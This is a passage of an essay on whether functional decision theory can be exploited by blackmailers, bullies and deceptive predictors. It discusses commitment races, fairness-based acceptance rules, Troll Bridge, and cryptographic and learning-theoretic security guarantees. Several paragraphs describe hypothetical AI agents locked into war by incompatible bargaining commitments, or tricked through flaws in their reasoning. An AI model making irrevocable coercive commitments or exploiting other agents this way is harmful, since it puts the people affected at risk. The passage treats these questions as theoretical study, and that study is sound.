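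A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a rational proposer has just as much reason to be fair to somewho always refuses less than half as to someone who refuses low offers at random, while an over-optimistic proposer may make the randomiser a low offer and hope to get lucky. The objection seems right about incentives. The advantage of randomising is that when a low offer comes anyway, the responder sometimes accepts it, so the money isn't always lost.

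Against a proposer who offers $1 whatever she does, the responder averages about $0.56, when she could have had $1 by always accepting. She pays this price every time she meets a real rock. Whether it is worth paying depends on how many proposers are rocks. Suppose that some proposers always offer $1 and the rest foresee her policy and choose their best offer. If she accepts everything, they all offer her the minimum of $1. If she follows Yudkowsky's rule, she averages $0.56 from the rocks and gets $5 from the others, which is better as long as more than one proposer in ten adapts to her. (Flatly refusing anything below $5 requires more than one in five.)

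The rule also answers an objection from a reader of Samin's post, who argued that the $9 rock must be more rational than an agent who settles for $1. Against a responder who randomises, the rock averages less than $5 and would have done better by offering an even split. It still averages about nine times as much as the responder.

In Chicken, the corresponding policy is to swerve 97% of the time when the other driver has no steering wheel. He then averages 1.85 points, less than the 2 he could have had by tossing the coin. The driver who follows this policy hits him the other 3% of the time, so she averages about −4 points instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving. Deliberately risking a collision is much harder to recommend than sometimes forgoing a dollar.

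### Boulders and hagglers

Samin's post advises treating a player whose behaviour is completely fixed like any other. The responder should look at the demand and ignore what lies behind it. If she knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, she should not give in. This would be convenient, because natural fanatics are so hard to tell from manufactured ones. But a commenter asks what she should do if she is driving and a boulder rolls towards her. She knows nothing about a boulder's payoffs, yet she should swerve. However, swerving for boulders gives other agents an incentive to look like boulders.

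Samin replies that by a "stone" he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs are known. An agent should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody sent to influence her, which is a threat by proxy. So she still has to find out where the boulder came from, even though the rule was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Haggling causes a different problem, because a proposer can open with $1 and then offer $5 if the responder rejects it. If she treats each offer separately, she accepts $1 about five times in nine and $5 the rest of the time, so he averages about $7.22 and she averages $2.78. Refusing to consider any more unfair offers after the first doesn't help her, since his second offer is fair. Samin suggests rejecting all opening offers, explaining the policy, and randomising only when the other side's offer is clearly final.

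The commenter who raised the problem was not convinced. People sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as finding, after trying to sell elsewhere, that their goods are worth less than they thought. A responder who refuses to reopen negotiations will miss some good bargains, but one who agrees can't always tell new information from a tactic. The commenter knew of no strategy that avoids both problems.

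### What counts as fair

The rule depends on a figure for what is fair, and the two players may disagree about it. Suppose each thinks he deserves $6 and the other deserves $4. When one proposes to keep $6, the other accepts with a probability just under 4/6, so they both get nothing about a third of the time. If each thinks he deserves $8 and the other $2, they both get nothing about three-quarters of the time.

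Such disagreements don't require bad faith. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that each think a little about game theory and resolve to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

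If two people are sharing $10, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them $5 each. If one of them cannot use more than $5, the Nash solution still gives each of them $5, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that person $3.33 and the other $6.67. If each insists on the solution that gives him more, their demands total $11.67. Yudkowsky's rule would reduce this conflict considerably, because if the second person proposes to keep $6.67, the first accepts almost three times in four.

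People whose offers keep being rejected could revise their ideas of fairness until they agree. A commenter on Samin's post fears that anyone who does this becomes exploitable again, because an opponent can profit by holding out until she changes her mind. But the commenter adds that without revision, the rule could be almost as wasteful as never giving in, since real negotiations involve far more than dividing $10. Samin thinks that children learning to share may converge this way, but that adults dealing with aliens should probably not revise their ideas of fairness, and certainly not towards anything lopsided.

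Another commenter denies that the rule gives a victim any special advantage over someone who threatens her. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that he will find it best to leave her alone or she will find it best to pay. He might inspect her idea of fairness and punish her in proportion to how far it departs from his own. Yudkowsky would turn down anything less than $9 from opponents who try to stay one step ahead, so that extra cunning doesn't help them. A critic observed that someone who does this still loses whatever the opponent was offering.

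FDT alone does not imply that $5 is the right figure. Yudkowsky expects an agent with a theory like FDT to refuse any offer below $9.99 from a CDT agent, who will foresee the refusal and offer $9.99. This is the stupid winner's strategy, which works well against people who are known to yield. The even split has to come from something outside FDT, such as the symmetry of the game or a shared expectation that both players will insist on it.

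### Whether there is a general solution

Wei Dai doubted that the commitment race has a good solution even in theory. He had thought about it on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to get from Yudkowsky's rule for one game to a decision theory that would produce such rules. He found it just as plausible that everyone will try to win the race by being as clever as possible, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution should look like. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the acceptance rule to voters bargaining with a candidate, includes a similar admission that the rule relies on theorems that "we currently lack the representational framework to prove".

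In a later reply to Wei Dai, Kokotajlo went further, suggesting that there may be no simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or the updateless theories that does well among many different agents who can study one another and make binding commitments. Most humans might outperform the best of these algorithms. He suggests looking at messier protections. For example, an agent could maximise expected utility but refuse to do anything she recognises as letting herself be exploited. She could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until she had a sound way of bargaining, and borrow norms of fairness that have worked in human history. If enough agents have habits like these, bullying often leads to fights, and the incentive to commit early to outrageous demands weakens or reverses.

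These habits protect an agent only as well as she can recognise exploitation. A critic adds that bullies can follow the same reasoning and refuse on principle to settle for a fair share, because they would lose bargaining power if they did. Kokotajlo replies that bullies still don't exploit an agent who never gives in to threats, since they gain nothing from her, though she may be very unhappy.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains why making agents updateless doesn't remove the difficulty. Soto sees a trade-off. An agent who lets what she learns about an opponent affect her later acts can respond well to him, but he may exploit that dependence. Ignoring what she learns prevents this manipulation but may lead her into a fight she could have avoided.

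Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since she can react to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that her earlier self must decide which reactions to allow using only the beliefs she starts with. In the game of Chicken above, a driver who starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the other has already thrown out his wheel will throw out her own, while one who starts at 10% will wait. Each has chosen the best policy given her starting belief, and FDT does not specify which belief to start with.

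Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be intelligent enough to solve this problem. Soto compares it to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a bit more than their share. He has seen no convincing argument that the first ability will grow faster than the second. The comparison is only suggestive, because bargaining, unlike Go, can benefit both sides, but it casts doubt on the assumption that intelligence will be enough.

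A reader of Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent keeps to her policy whatever she observes but always responds to what she calculates, so she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepts that she would lose some value. For example, she would take $1 from the stupid winner. Soto doubts that all other agents would give up the chance to exploit her.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), address a narrower problem. An agent who commits herself early may not have imagined some of the opponents she will meet, such as a driver who has already thrown out his steering wheel. They propose that when she becomes aware of such a possibility, she should work out what she would have believed at the start had she thought of it, and keep her commitment only if it still looks best by those beliefs. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*,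 a commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value, and the authors replied that she gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. The proposal lets her correct an oversight, but she and her opponent may still start from different beliefs, and Soto thinks that the trade-off remains.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent who uses it carefully. But some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents and makes mistakes harder to undo. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could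 instead make a commitment that lapses if the demands turn out to be incompatible. But each may fear that the other will see this and demand more, and so prefer a commitment that doesn't lapse. The agenda therefore concentrates on reducing the harm from failed bargains by changing how agents negotiate in ways that leave all of them better off.

The most optimistic treatment is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose author partly retracted it within days. It argues that an agent can think for as long as she likes, provided that she commits before she looks at her opponent's commitment. To avoid disaster when the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, plus half a percent of the pie for every percent by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each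 ends up with 47%. The penalty is mild only when the overlap is small. If both demanded 60%, each would be left with 20%.

The author then noticed a flaw. An agent seems to gain by making an exception for opponents who turned themselves into rocks before they could have known about the exception, since her leniency couldn't have encouraged them. But if agents generally reason this way, turning oneself into a rock wins again, at least for someone who does it without knowing that it will win. A commenter had given the usual answer to threats by proxy, that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. The commenter had also argued that if most of the rocks people meet were once unfair bargainers, people will become suspicious of all rocks and refuse them, and the trick will stop working. The author at first thought that minds too simple to simulate the agent could not foresee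 her refusal, but came to think that her decision might rest on simpler reasoning that they could foresee.

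## Deceiving the agent about what depends on its decision

An FDT agent refuses to pay in Mechanical Blackmail because her graph shows that the blackmailer's choice of victims depends on how she would respond. Yudkowsky and Soares simply give her that graph. Judea Pearl has explained in detail how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and it is not clear that Pearl's framework could accommodate them.

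Yudkowsky and Soares also compare agents only in situations that the agents understand correctly. They remark that we learn little about someone's skill at making decisions if she thinks she is playing checkers when the game is chess. This is a sensible way to compare theories, but an adversary has no reason to leave the agent's understanding intact. He can pose as an accurate predictor or hide that he is one. Yudkowsky and Soares take some comfort in the human ability to notice when somebody is predicting us, but people are often wrong about this too, as when they believe fortune-tellers.

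### Two mistakes about a blackmailer

Suppose again that the ransom is $1,000 and the damage $1,000,000. The blackmailer may be a perfect predictor who threatens only people who would pay, or he may predict nothing and threaten everybody. The victim's losses are:

| | Her policy is to refuse | Her policy is to pay |
|---|---|---|
| He predicts perfectly | $0 | $1,000 |
| He threatens everybody | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

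If she wrongly believes that he predicts her decision, she refuses to pay and he ruins her, although $1,000 would have saved her. If she wrongly believes that he doesn't predict it, he threatens her because he foresees that she will pay, and she does. The first mistake costs her $999,000 and the second costs her $1,000, even though she applies FDT correctly in both cases, because the graph she applies it to is false.

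The threshold rule applies here with her doubt in place of the error rate, so she refuses only if, before any letter arrives, she is more than 99.9% sure that he is a predictor. Somebody who wants to see her ruined must therefore convince her almost completely that he can predict her. A predictor who wants her money only has to leave her with a doubt of more than one in a thousand, which is much easier. Unlike a false fanatic, who has to invent a story about enjoying cruelty, he can say nothing about how he chooses his victims, as long as he keeps his demand small. At a ransom of $500,000, she would refuse once she was more than half sure that he was a predictor.

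An ordinary blackmailer has no reason to pose as a predictor, since an FDT agent who believed him would refuse. Posing is more profitable when the impostor offers a prize. Suppose a con man charges $5,000 to play Newcomb's problem, puts $1,000 in box A and always leaves box B empty. An FDT or EDT agent who gives him a 1% chance of being a perfect predictor expects $10,000 from taking only box B, so she pays to play and loses her $5,000. A CDT agent foresees that she would take both boxes and that a real predictor would have left box B empty, so she won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

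The FDT agent's bet is a good one if one in a hundred such showmen is genuine. The con man profits by making her overestimate the chance that he is genuine, and the larger the prize he promises, the less he has to raise her estimate. If he promises a trillion dollars, a chance of one in a hundred million has an expected value of $10,000.

An adversary who merely claims that the stakes are enormous, however, does not need a predictor. A stranger can threaten to cause a trillion dollars of damage unless his victim gives him $1,000. Anyone who maximises expected utility and gives his claim a probability of one in a hundred million has the same reason to pay, whether she follows CDT, EDT or FDT. Any defence has to come from how she assigns probabilities to extraordinary claims, or from a limit on how much any outcome can matter to her.

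### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

These examples assume that there is a fact about whether the blackmailer predicted the victim. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no such fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates the answer. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct. By the same reasoning, nothing determines whether a predictor's model runs the agent's algorithm, so FDT doesn't determine what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem.

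Bentham's Bulldog adds that a predictor will rarely run an exact simulation of the agent. The predictor's program will only resemble hers to some degree, as siblings or successive versions of an AI model resemble each other. To apply FDT, she must then know what the predictor's program would have output if hers had, impossibly, output something else. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that would determine this, and concludes that FDT gives no recommendation unless the simulation is exact.

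If that is right, FDT offers little security. Where it gives no verdict, something else, such as fear or habit, will determine what the victim does, and a blackmailer will base his prediction on that instead.

The predictor can also choose how to forecast. MacAskill points out that one can predict people without running anything like their algorithm. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, expecting the agent to take it. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between prediction and choice in such cases as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes.

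Suppose a blackmailer threatens Scots because most Scots paid last year. If one Scottish woman's refusal would not change his habits, she is right to pay. But if other Scots reason as she does and they all refuse, blackmailing Scots will stop being profitable. Whether she should refuse depends on whether her decision and theirs depend on the same function, and MacAskill thinks questions of this kind have no answer.

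There is also no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. In another of MacAskill's examples, a physical process makes people take one box and also puts money in it. He then adds an onlooker who observes the process and fills the box accordingly. At first the onlooker hardly understands what he is doing, but in later versions he understands more and more. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, although almost nothing has changed. A blackmailer who knew where that point was could keep his methods just crude enough that his victims would pay.

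Bentham's Bulldog objects that FDT becomes an updateless version of EDT if the agent uses statistics in place of the missing facts, asking how likely a threat would seem to her if she learned that her procedure refuses threats. Suppose a predictor looks for a gene that inclines people to take two boxes. Learning that her procedure takes one box would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box, although her decision doesn't influence the gene or anyone who reads it. This is a problem for defenders of FDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue against EDT partly on the grounds that an agent who follows it can be exploited by anyone able to produce correlations between her acts and bad news.

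Defenders have an answer for some cases. One commenter imagines two copies of a program playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The copies are written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Either player can prove that translating a program between the languages never changes its behaviour, and so conclude that they will either both cooperate or both betray each other, without deciding whether the two programs are really the same. This seems a good reply to the puzzle about the calculators. But a player must see both programs to construct such a proof, and a blackmailer can refuse to show his program.

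FDT can also require an agent to suppose something impossible. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommends one-boxing, then on the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, box B would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square. An agent who reasoned this way about a blackmailer could conclude anything about what he would do if she refused.

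Although Alexander Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, he thinks in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that this problem is narrower than it looks and can be solved. Most people don't know which function describes their decision-making, so they can suppose that their procedure, whatever it is, outputs "refuse". This supposition is possible because they might have had a different procedure. The difficulty arises only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs, as an AI that can read its own source code might be. Even then, philosophers have several theories of how to reason about impossible suppositions. Kocurek prefers to treat such suppositions as changes in how the agent interprets its own words.

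This may rescue the supposition, but the victim must still find out whether the blackmailer's forecast would change if her procedure did. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs lead to the highest payoffs in a range of typical situations. That could work well against typical opponents, but an adversary would look for situations unlike those the agent learned from, or try to influence what it learned.

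### A pragmatic version

The 2026 defence of FDT that recasts Bomb as ransomware proposes a "pragmatic" FDT, under which an agent relies only on matches between processes that she can find, check and use. It does not try to define when two algorithms are the same. Two processes match if they always agree once the inputs and outputs of one are translated into those of the other. MacAskill's calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one display into the other, whatever their makers intended. A match may also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a very low offer and have nothing else in common.

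The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and how much she expects from it.
2. She searches for likely matches between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if the matching process changed along with hers. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT says.
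4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the CDT act. If none does, she performs the CDT act.

In the blackmail case, the CDT act is to pay. If the agent finds a match between her response and the blackmailer's forecast, she still refuses only when she is more than 99.9% sure the match is real. If she finds no match, she now has a definite instruction to pay.

The author says that when others try to extort the agent by reasoning about predictions, she does not act on the match between her decision and the prediction of it, and returns to CDT. That protects her in XOR blackmail, where a CDT agent throws the letter away. In Mechanical Blackmail, however, CDT would make her pay, so she is safe there only if she acts on the match.

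Pragmatic FDT does make MacAskill's sudden switches less mysterious, because its recommendation changes where a usable match appears. An agent takes two boxes from a predictor who guesses by nationality and one box from a predictor who simulates her. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality. Deception about what depends on a decision can also help the victim of blackmail. With the same ability, she could refuse in the simulation and pay in reality. The predictor would then leave her alone, and if someone threatened her anyway, she would lose only the ransom.

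Most victims will have to investigate instead, and the author suggests several methods. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest matches to recognise. Identical code on two machines also matches, unless differences in timing or faulty hardware interfere. When the agent can't see inside a process, she can give it many different inputs and look for one where its behaviour differs from hers. If someone claims to be a predictor, she should check his record and run randomised trials, in case he is relying on a superficial correlation, such as one involving a gene. She should be moderately sceptical of a person who claims to read intentions and very sceptical of one who claims to see the future. She should also check whether the claim fits everything else she knows.

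This is good advice when someone wants her to believe him. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has good reason to demonstrate that he can detect lies, but a blackmailer who predicts his victims benefits from their doubts and will not volunteer for trials. Even if he did, she would have to watch him make about 3,000 predictions without a mistake to be 95% confident that he errs less than once in a thousand times. And a perfect record would show only how he behaves during trials. A spiteful man could predict honestly 3,000 times for small stakes and then threaten her regardless of what he foresaw.

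The author admits that some set-ups will defeat the agent. In one, a match exists only if the agent can't find it, so she would contradict herself if she assumed that she could always find one. A blackmailer can come close to this set-up by threatening only people who won't realise that he has predicted them.

Another is a predictor, usually called Omega, who rewards her for taking her second-best option. For example, Omega might work out which of two boxes her procedure ranks first and put $1,000,000 in the other. If she anticipates this and changes her ranking, the money will be in the box she now ranks second. As in Skalse's two-box problem, she misses a prize but loses no money of her own.

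### The troll at the bridge

Researchers suggested in 2020 that even a superintelligent system might have stable decision-theoretic delusions that an adversary could exploit. The best-developed example concerns agents that try to deduce what would follow from each of their possible acts. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses a decision theory of this kind, based on searching for proofs, and another based on graphs. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski describes how a troll could stop such a proof-based agent from crossing a safe bridge. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

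The agent gets 10 points for crossing safely, 0 for wading through the stream, and −10 if the bridge blows up while she is on it. The troll blows it up if she crosses for a bad reason, which here means that her logic is inconsistent. She looks for proofs of what she would get from each act and chooses the act with the highest payoff she can prove. (In an earlier version without a troll, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one act earns 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the alternative earns 5.)

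Let *S* be the statement "if she crosses, she gets −10". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that she can prove *S*.
2. Suppose that she crosses anyway.
3. Because of the way she chooses, she must also have proved that crossing would bring her 0 or 10.
4. Her proofs contradict one another, so her logic is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and she gets −10.
6. So if she can prove *S*, then *S* is true.

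The agent can follow this argument herself. Löb's theorem states that if a system like hers can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S*. So she proves that crossing would give her −10, and she wades through the stream instead. Yet if her logic is consistent, the troll would have let her cross.

In this version her caution is understandable, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But she is also certain that the bridge would have blown up, which is odd, as though crossing it could make arithmetic inconsistent. A commenter thought her reasoning quite sane, because she would cross only if she had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would require her to prove her own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski compares her to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it. The player has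 no grounds for calling the move mad until she has considered what it leads to, assuming she is sane.

The mistake is clearer when the agent weighs probabilities. She has a rule here that if she is certain she won't take an act, she takes it at once. Without this rule, she might reject a good act merely because she had proved that she would reject it. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of this rule. By a similar argument, she concludes that crossing is bound to end in an explosion. She then gives up the chance of 10 points, even if she would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

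Experience may not help. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent who learns from repeated crossings and reliably earns 10 points, perhaps for a long time, until she finds the proof and never crosses again.

The troll risks less than a blackmailer does. A blackmailer whose victim refuses must back down or carry out a threat that hurts him too, but a troll facing a consistent agent never has to do anything to the bridge. He could also profit from her by running a ferry to the same place and charging 9 points. She would take it, since the 1 point she has left is better than the 0 she gets from the stream. Demski says that such cases might matter if an alien superintelligence set out to trick an AI built by humans, but he does not consider this a high-priority worry. The example is mainly a test for theories of logical counterfactuals.

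It is not a direct objection to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it. A correct graph has no arrow from the agent's decision to the consistency of arithmetic, so an agent who uses one crosses. But they mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope to do without the graph, by treating "my procedure outputs this" as information and working out what else would probably be true. Demski's later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), argues that almost any theory of this sort fails at the bridge.

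One way to resist the troll is to let the agent's estimate of what would happen if she crossed differ from what she would expect on learning that she had crossed. She could then still value crossing at 10 after proving that it would end badly, and the argument would fail. But *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also maintains that if the two estimates differ, someone can construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose. She can avoid those bets by computing one estimate from the other so that they are always equal, but she is then vulnerable to the troll.

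Demski's proposed solution is for the two estimates to agree in real situations but not necessarily inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent values crossing at 10 by both measures. Within the troll's argument, she imagines having proved that crossing is disastrous. This lowers only what she would expect on learning that she had crossed. The other estimate stays at 10, so she would still cross, and for a good reason. The troll would then leave the bridge intact, so the proof fails and the two estimates never differ in reality. In 2021 Demski had not yet worked out how to build an agent whose estimates would agree in this way except by coincidence.

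## What a secure version would have to guarantee

A policy of refusing deters an ordinary blackmailer but not a fanatic, so asking whether FDT is secure makes little sense without specifying the adversary. For decades, cryptographers have defined security by stating what the adversary can see, how much he can compute, how many of the participants he controls and how he is prepared to behave. For example, they can prove that a group will compute a result correctly and privately as long as the adversary controls fewer than a third of its members. Such a system still counts as secure even though an adversary who controlled every member could wreck it.

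### Malicious and rational adversaries

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) describes a game whose outcome depends on computing power. One player picks a number, applies a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and sends the result to a second player, who wins if he recovers the number. The second player always wins if he has unlimited computing power, but almost always loses with a realistic amount.

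What the adversary wants matters as much. Cryptographers traditionally assume a malicious adversary, who may break the rules in any way at all, even at a cost to himself. A newer line of work assumes a rational one, who breaks them only when he gains by it. (The covert adversary falls in between. He is willing to cheat but doesn't want anyone to catch him.)

Designers can achieve more against rational adversaries than against malicious ones. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) considers a sender and a receiver who communicate over several channels, some of them under an adversary's control. Several of the paper's protocols provide kinds of protection against "timid" adversaries that are provably impossible against malicious ones. Timid adversaries fear detection, so they do best by leaving the messages alone. The paper leaves mixtures of malicious and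 rational adversaries to future work, but an FDT agent is likely to face such a mixture.

*SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of security for cryptocurrencies, describes a standard called attack-payoff security, under which an adversary has no incentive to depart from the protocol. The survey notes that ignoring irrational attackers is an important drawback of this standard, since defenders often don't know what an attacker wants. FDT's protection against blackmail also depends on the attacker's incentives. The LessWrong commenter who called the theory insecure against pathological hostility was holding it to the malicious standard, which requires security even against adversaries who attack without regard to their own payoff.

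A guarantee against rational adversaries must specify what they may want. Halpern (2008) points out in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that behaviour often looks irrational only because we are wrong about someone's preferences. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing, which made sense because sharing brought them no benefit and some legal risk. Yet the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because they enjoyed providing everyone's music. A blackmailer who enjoys ruining FDT agents is rational in the same sense.

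### Five guarantees

A secure version of FDT could aim to guarantee any of the following. Payoffs here are averages over any coins the agent tosses.

- Worst-case floor: whatever anyone else does, she never gets less than a stated amount. The strictest version requires the highest floor that any policy offers, so she must follow the maximin policy.
- Deterrence: no responsive adversary who foresees her policy gains more by threatening her than by leaving her alone.
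- Bounded loss: an unresponsive adversary never costs her more than a stated amount above what she would have lost with the best policy against him.
- No reward for hostility: nobody does better, by the values he starts with, by changing his values, binding himself or building a proxy in order to threaten her.
- Honest trade: when a partner who keeps his word proposes a deal that would benefit both of them, she gets at least a stated share of what she would have gained by trusting him.

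In terms of the four meanings of "exploitable", someone who objects that adversaries can harm FDT agents wants a floor or a bounded loss, while someone who objects that adversaries can profit from them wants deterrence. A theory can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

### The floor against deterrence

Suppose a blackmailer can make a single demand, with a ransom of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000.

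| Her policy | If he leaves her alone | If he threatens her | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The maximin policy is to pay, because paying gives the blackmailer's target the best worst-case outcome. But a responsive blackmailer who foresees this earns $1,000 by threatening her, so the policy doesn't deter threats. Refusing deters them but makes her worst-case outcome worse. The maximin rule doesn't count the benefit of deterrence, because making a threat less likely doesn't change the worst case.

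She can soften the conflict by refusing at random, provided that a refused threat costs the blackmailer something. In Mechanical Blackmail it costs him $1,000,000. If she refuses one threat in a thousand, he collects $999 on average and loses $1,000, so he is better off leaving her alone. Somebody who threatens her anyway costs her $1,999 on average, which is far closer to the payer's $1,000 than to the refuser's $1,000,000. The less a refusal costs him, the more often she has to refuse:

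| Cost to him of a refused threat | She must refuse at least | Her floor |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% of threats | about −$2,000 |
| $100,000 | 1% | about −$10,900 |
| $1,000 | 50% | −$500,500 |
| $0 | 100% | −$1,000,000 |

This also improves on the earlier calculation, in which 0.2% of blackmailers were fanatics and the victim lost an average of $2,000 per blackmailer by refusing everyone, or $1,000 by paying everyone. If a refused threat costs an ordinary blackmailer $1,000,000, refusing one threat in a thousand costs the victim about $4 per blackmailer, and she doesn't need to recognise the fanatics. These are averages, however, and one in a thousand of the people a fanatic threatens will still be ruined by the policy. The blackmailer must also be unable to predict the coin, or he will threaten her only when she is going to pay.

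Repeated demands can remove the conflict. A victim who pays 1,000 demands loses $1,000,000, as much as publication would have cost her, and the blackmailer still has the secret. If he could make more demands than that, she could lose more by always paying than by refusing from the start, so the maximin policy is to refuse. This assumes that he can do the damage only once. If he has a new secret each time, every refusal risks another $1,000,000, and the maximin policy is to pay.

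### Partners and bullies

Requiring a high guaranteed minimum payoff also hinders honest trade, because anyone who relies on a partner can lose out if the partner lets them down. In Halpern's bargaining example, each person gets 2 if everyone stays at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Leaving guarantees 1, so the maximin policy is to leave, even when everyone else would have stayed.

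Staying is resilient in Halpern's sense, because nobody gains by leaving, even as part of a coalition. But it is not immune, because one person who leaves hurts everyone who stays. Resilience resembles deterrence, and immunity resembles bounded loss. Halpern reports that strategies with both properties do not exist in general, though they can when the players have a trusted mediator. A large enough group can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. The standard construction needs at least seven participants to withstand one self-interested cheat and one player who may do anything, but a blackmailer and his victim make only two.

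Repetition lets a player try cooperating while giving up almost none of her guaranteed payoff. Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* uses as an illustration a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while his partner gets 0. Defecting therefore guarantees at least 1 a round. A player who cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move gets 3 a round from a partner who does the same. Against someone who always defects, she gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 0.99 over 100 rounds.

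Repetition doesn't necessarily deter bullies. Powers and Shoham designed an algorithm that provably earns close to its maximin payoff, or better, against any opponent in a long enough game, and close to the most it could earn against opponents whose behaviour is fixed. They then entered it in a tournament against other algorithms, including a bully that commits to whatever works best against an opponent who adapts. The new algorithm "will always yield" to this bully. In their version of Chicken, the driver who yields to a daring opponent gets 1, which is also the maximin payoff, and the opponent gets 4. The algorithm therefore meets its minimum guarantee while giving the bully the highest payoff in the game.

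Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, want a learner to avoid exploitation by antagonists and reach efficient outcomes with cooperative partners. The bully case shows that "avoiding exploitation" has to mean more than getting the maximin payoff.

### Two kinds of regret

Research on learning algorithms makes the conflict between bounded loss and deterrence precise. A learner's regret is her total loss over many rounds minus what she would have lost by making the best single choice in every round. The usual measure, external regret, assumes that the adversary would have behaved the same way if she had chosen differently. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes policy regret, which accounts for how he would have reacted. The two measures are equal if her choices don't influence him.

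Suppose a blackmailer with a fresh secret each round always threatens people who pay and mistakenly threatens refusers 0.09% of the time. Per round, the averages are:

| Her policy | Loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1,000 | $0 | $100 |
| Always refuse | $900 | about $899 | $0 |

The payer has made the best reply to every threat she received, but she would have received fewer threats if she had refused. The refuser has the better policy, but she could have paid off the threats she received for 90 cents a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that such conflicts can persist however long the game lasts. Against some adversaries, a learner whose average regret of one kind approaches zero must have substantial average regret of the other kind.

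FDT fits policy regret, because an FDT agent compares policies by the reactions each would provoke. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls policy regret the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt strategically. Schwarz and MacAskill judge the victim's act with the threat already in place, which is closer to external regret.

The FDT agent is given a graph that shows how her opponent reacts. A learner without one has to experiment, and Arora and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their adversary singles out one opening move. If the learner makes it, he punishes her in every later round, whatever she does. If she opens with any other move, he never punishes her. She can't know beforehand which move to avoid. Even if she is punished, her external regret is zero, because nothing she could do after the first round would help.

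The learner can do better if the adversary's memory is limited. She can repeat each choice in blocks longer than his memory and see how he responds once he remembers only that choice. With a fixed list of choices, playing a thousand times as many rounds reduces the bound on her average policy regret about tenfold. This is little help to a blackmail victim, because a trial period of refusing might cost her $1,000,000 before she learned anything.

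### What detection and costs can do

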